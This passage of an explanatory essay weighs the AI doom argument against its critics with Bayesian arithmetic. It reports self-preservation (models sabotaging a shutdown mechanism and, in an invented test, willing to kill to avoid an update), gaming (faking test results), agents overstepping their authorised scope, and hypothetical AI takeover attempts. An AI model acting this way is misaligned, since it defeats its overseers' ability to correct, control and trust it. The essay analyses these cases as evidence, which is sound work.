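Good behaviour is somewhat reassuring, because it lowers the total chance of danger from 50 to 31.5 per cent. But it also raises the chance that AI is dangerous only when it could win, and further good behaviour from weak systems could never bring the total below about 29 per cent. These results depend on the starting figures, and somebody who began with only a 2 per cent chance of this late danger would end up much more reassured.

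S.K.'s reply also assumes that an AI can judge its own chances well. Barnett and colleagues point out that an AI could be far from powerless and still be unable to take over, just as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If AI systems spend years at a similar level of power, some of those that want more should misjudge their position and try to take over too early. The longer capable systems go without such failed attempts, the less likely it is that hidden hostility is common.

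Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a slower pace would help. They compare AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave, which will all turn on their masters once grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can know this about dragons, because they don't exist, and that language models have become far more controllable since the first GPT. That record is evidence, but it comes entirely from systems too weak to defeat humans.

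### What the argument predicts for weaker systems

Yudkowsky and Soares do make some claims about existing AI. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that training produces a mixture of strange drives that lead to helpful behaviour under ordinary conditions. If so, we should expect the following:

- Models are helpful to most people most of the time, but depart from their makers' intentions in strange or high-pressure situations.
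- Models sometimes do things that they themselves describe as harmful. The supplement's main example is long conversations in which a chatbot feeds a user's delusions.
- Safety training leaves gaps, so people keep finding prompts that make a model ignore its rules.

These expectations could fail. A model that nobody could push into unwanted behaviour, however odd the situation, would count against the theory. But all three patterns were already familiar when the supplement appeared in 2025, so they show that the theory fits the facts, not that it predicted them. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, which might come from a new method or redesign itself. This possibility weakens all evidence from current models, including the misbehaviour they cite.

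An older and riskier prediction comes from Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material. According to one page, once an AI understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer and that there are programmers around it, it should by default start to reason that it doesn't want to be shut down and look for ways to prevent this. Today's leading models appear to have this understanding, so researchers can check whether they resist being shut down.

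### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on a task. The group noted that researchers had long predicted this. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, said that a closer look at the models' written reasoning suggested they were mostly trying to finish their assigned work. When his colleague changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, resistance fell to zero. The models complied even when told they would be deleted afterwards.

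A defender of the original experiment answered that some models had resisted despite explicit instructions, and that moving those instructions elsewhere in the prompt had increased the resistance. So the behaviour isn't fully explained, but it depends on wording much more than a stable wish to survive would. Some people reply that a model in an obviously artificial test is only playing a part. If so, the original sabotage was no better as evidence.

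Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a test by the AI company Anthropic, in which nine of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person in an invented scenario to avoid an update. They consider this a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues read it as a sign of human ones, since people also lie, cheat and protect themselves. They also stress that most conversations with AI involve no such behavior. S.K. doubts that human drives would be much comfort, given that ordinary Germans supported the Nazis. Another EA Forum commenter calls the question of alien preferences a red herring, because even one superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster. The commenters seem right that it matters little whether the drives are called alien or human. The risk of doom depends more on whether developers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and an invented scenario is only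 modest evidence about that.

Other cases distinguish the two sides even less. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a model that cheated on programming tasks by faking test results, but anyone familiar with the field would have expected some cheating. In 1998, before Yudkowsky's institute existed, researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A commenter who described that experiment warned readers not to mistake knowledge of a well-known problem for special insight.

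Two kinds of result from 2026 are open to the same disagreement. Some AI agents exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. In Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, this happens because training produces goals that only partly match the intended ones. Someone who trusts repeated testing can see it as a fault that developers have found while the agents are still weak enough to correct. In August, automated researchers reduced alignment failures. That fits the optimists' hope that AI will help make later AI safe, but a pessimist can answer that such work improves visible behaviour and may leave the underlying goals unchanged.

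### How much should one observation count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these readings. The odds of a claim after an observation are

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone who accepts the doom argument would give a 90 per cent chance that agents exceed their authorised scope, and someone who rejects it would give 60 per cent. Seeing it happen multiplies the odds that the argument is right by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. These probabilities and the others in the table are made up. The last column shows how the estimate changes for someone who starts by giving the argument a 20 per cent chance of being right.

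| Observation | If the argument is right | If it is wrong | Odds multiplied by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceed their authorised scope | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Agents never do so | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| Automated researchers reduce alignment failures | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 16% |
| In real use, an AI tries to seize power and fails | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |

The top two rows belong together because a person who treats misbehaviour as support for the argument has to treat its absence as evidence against it. In this case, its absence would have been much stronger evidence. Before seeing the result, this person should expect the two possible changes in their estimate, weighted by probability, to cancel out. Anyone who would become more worried if agents misbehaved, but no less worried if they behaved, is making a mistake in probability. So is an optimist who takes good behaviour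 as proof of safety and dismisses every failure as a bug.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 adds up slowly. It would take fifteen independent observations of that strength to move someone from 20 to 99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of worrying behaviour, which would raise 20 per cent to 74 if each had a ratio of 1.5 and all were independent. But companies train their models in similar ways, so the cases may largely reflect one fact about training. If they amounted to a single observation, they would raise 20 per cent only to 27.

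A failed attempt by an AI to seize power would be far more informative, because people who reject the argument don't expect one. Optimists would have comparable evidence if a safety method developed on weak models kept working, unchanged, on much stronger models that hadn't detected that they were being monitored. Both sides would need to write down their probabilities beforehand to learn as much as possible from either result, since otherwise each could decide afterward that it had expected that result all along.
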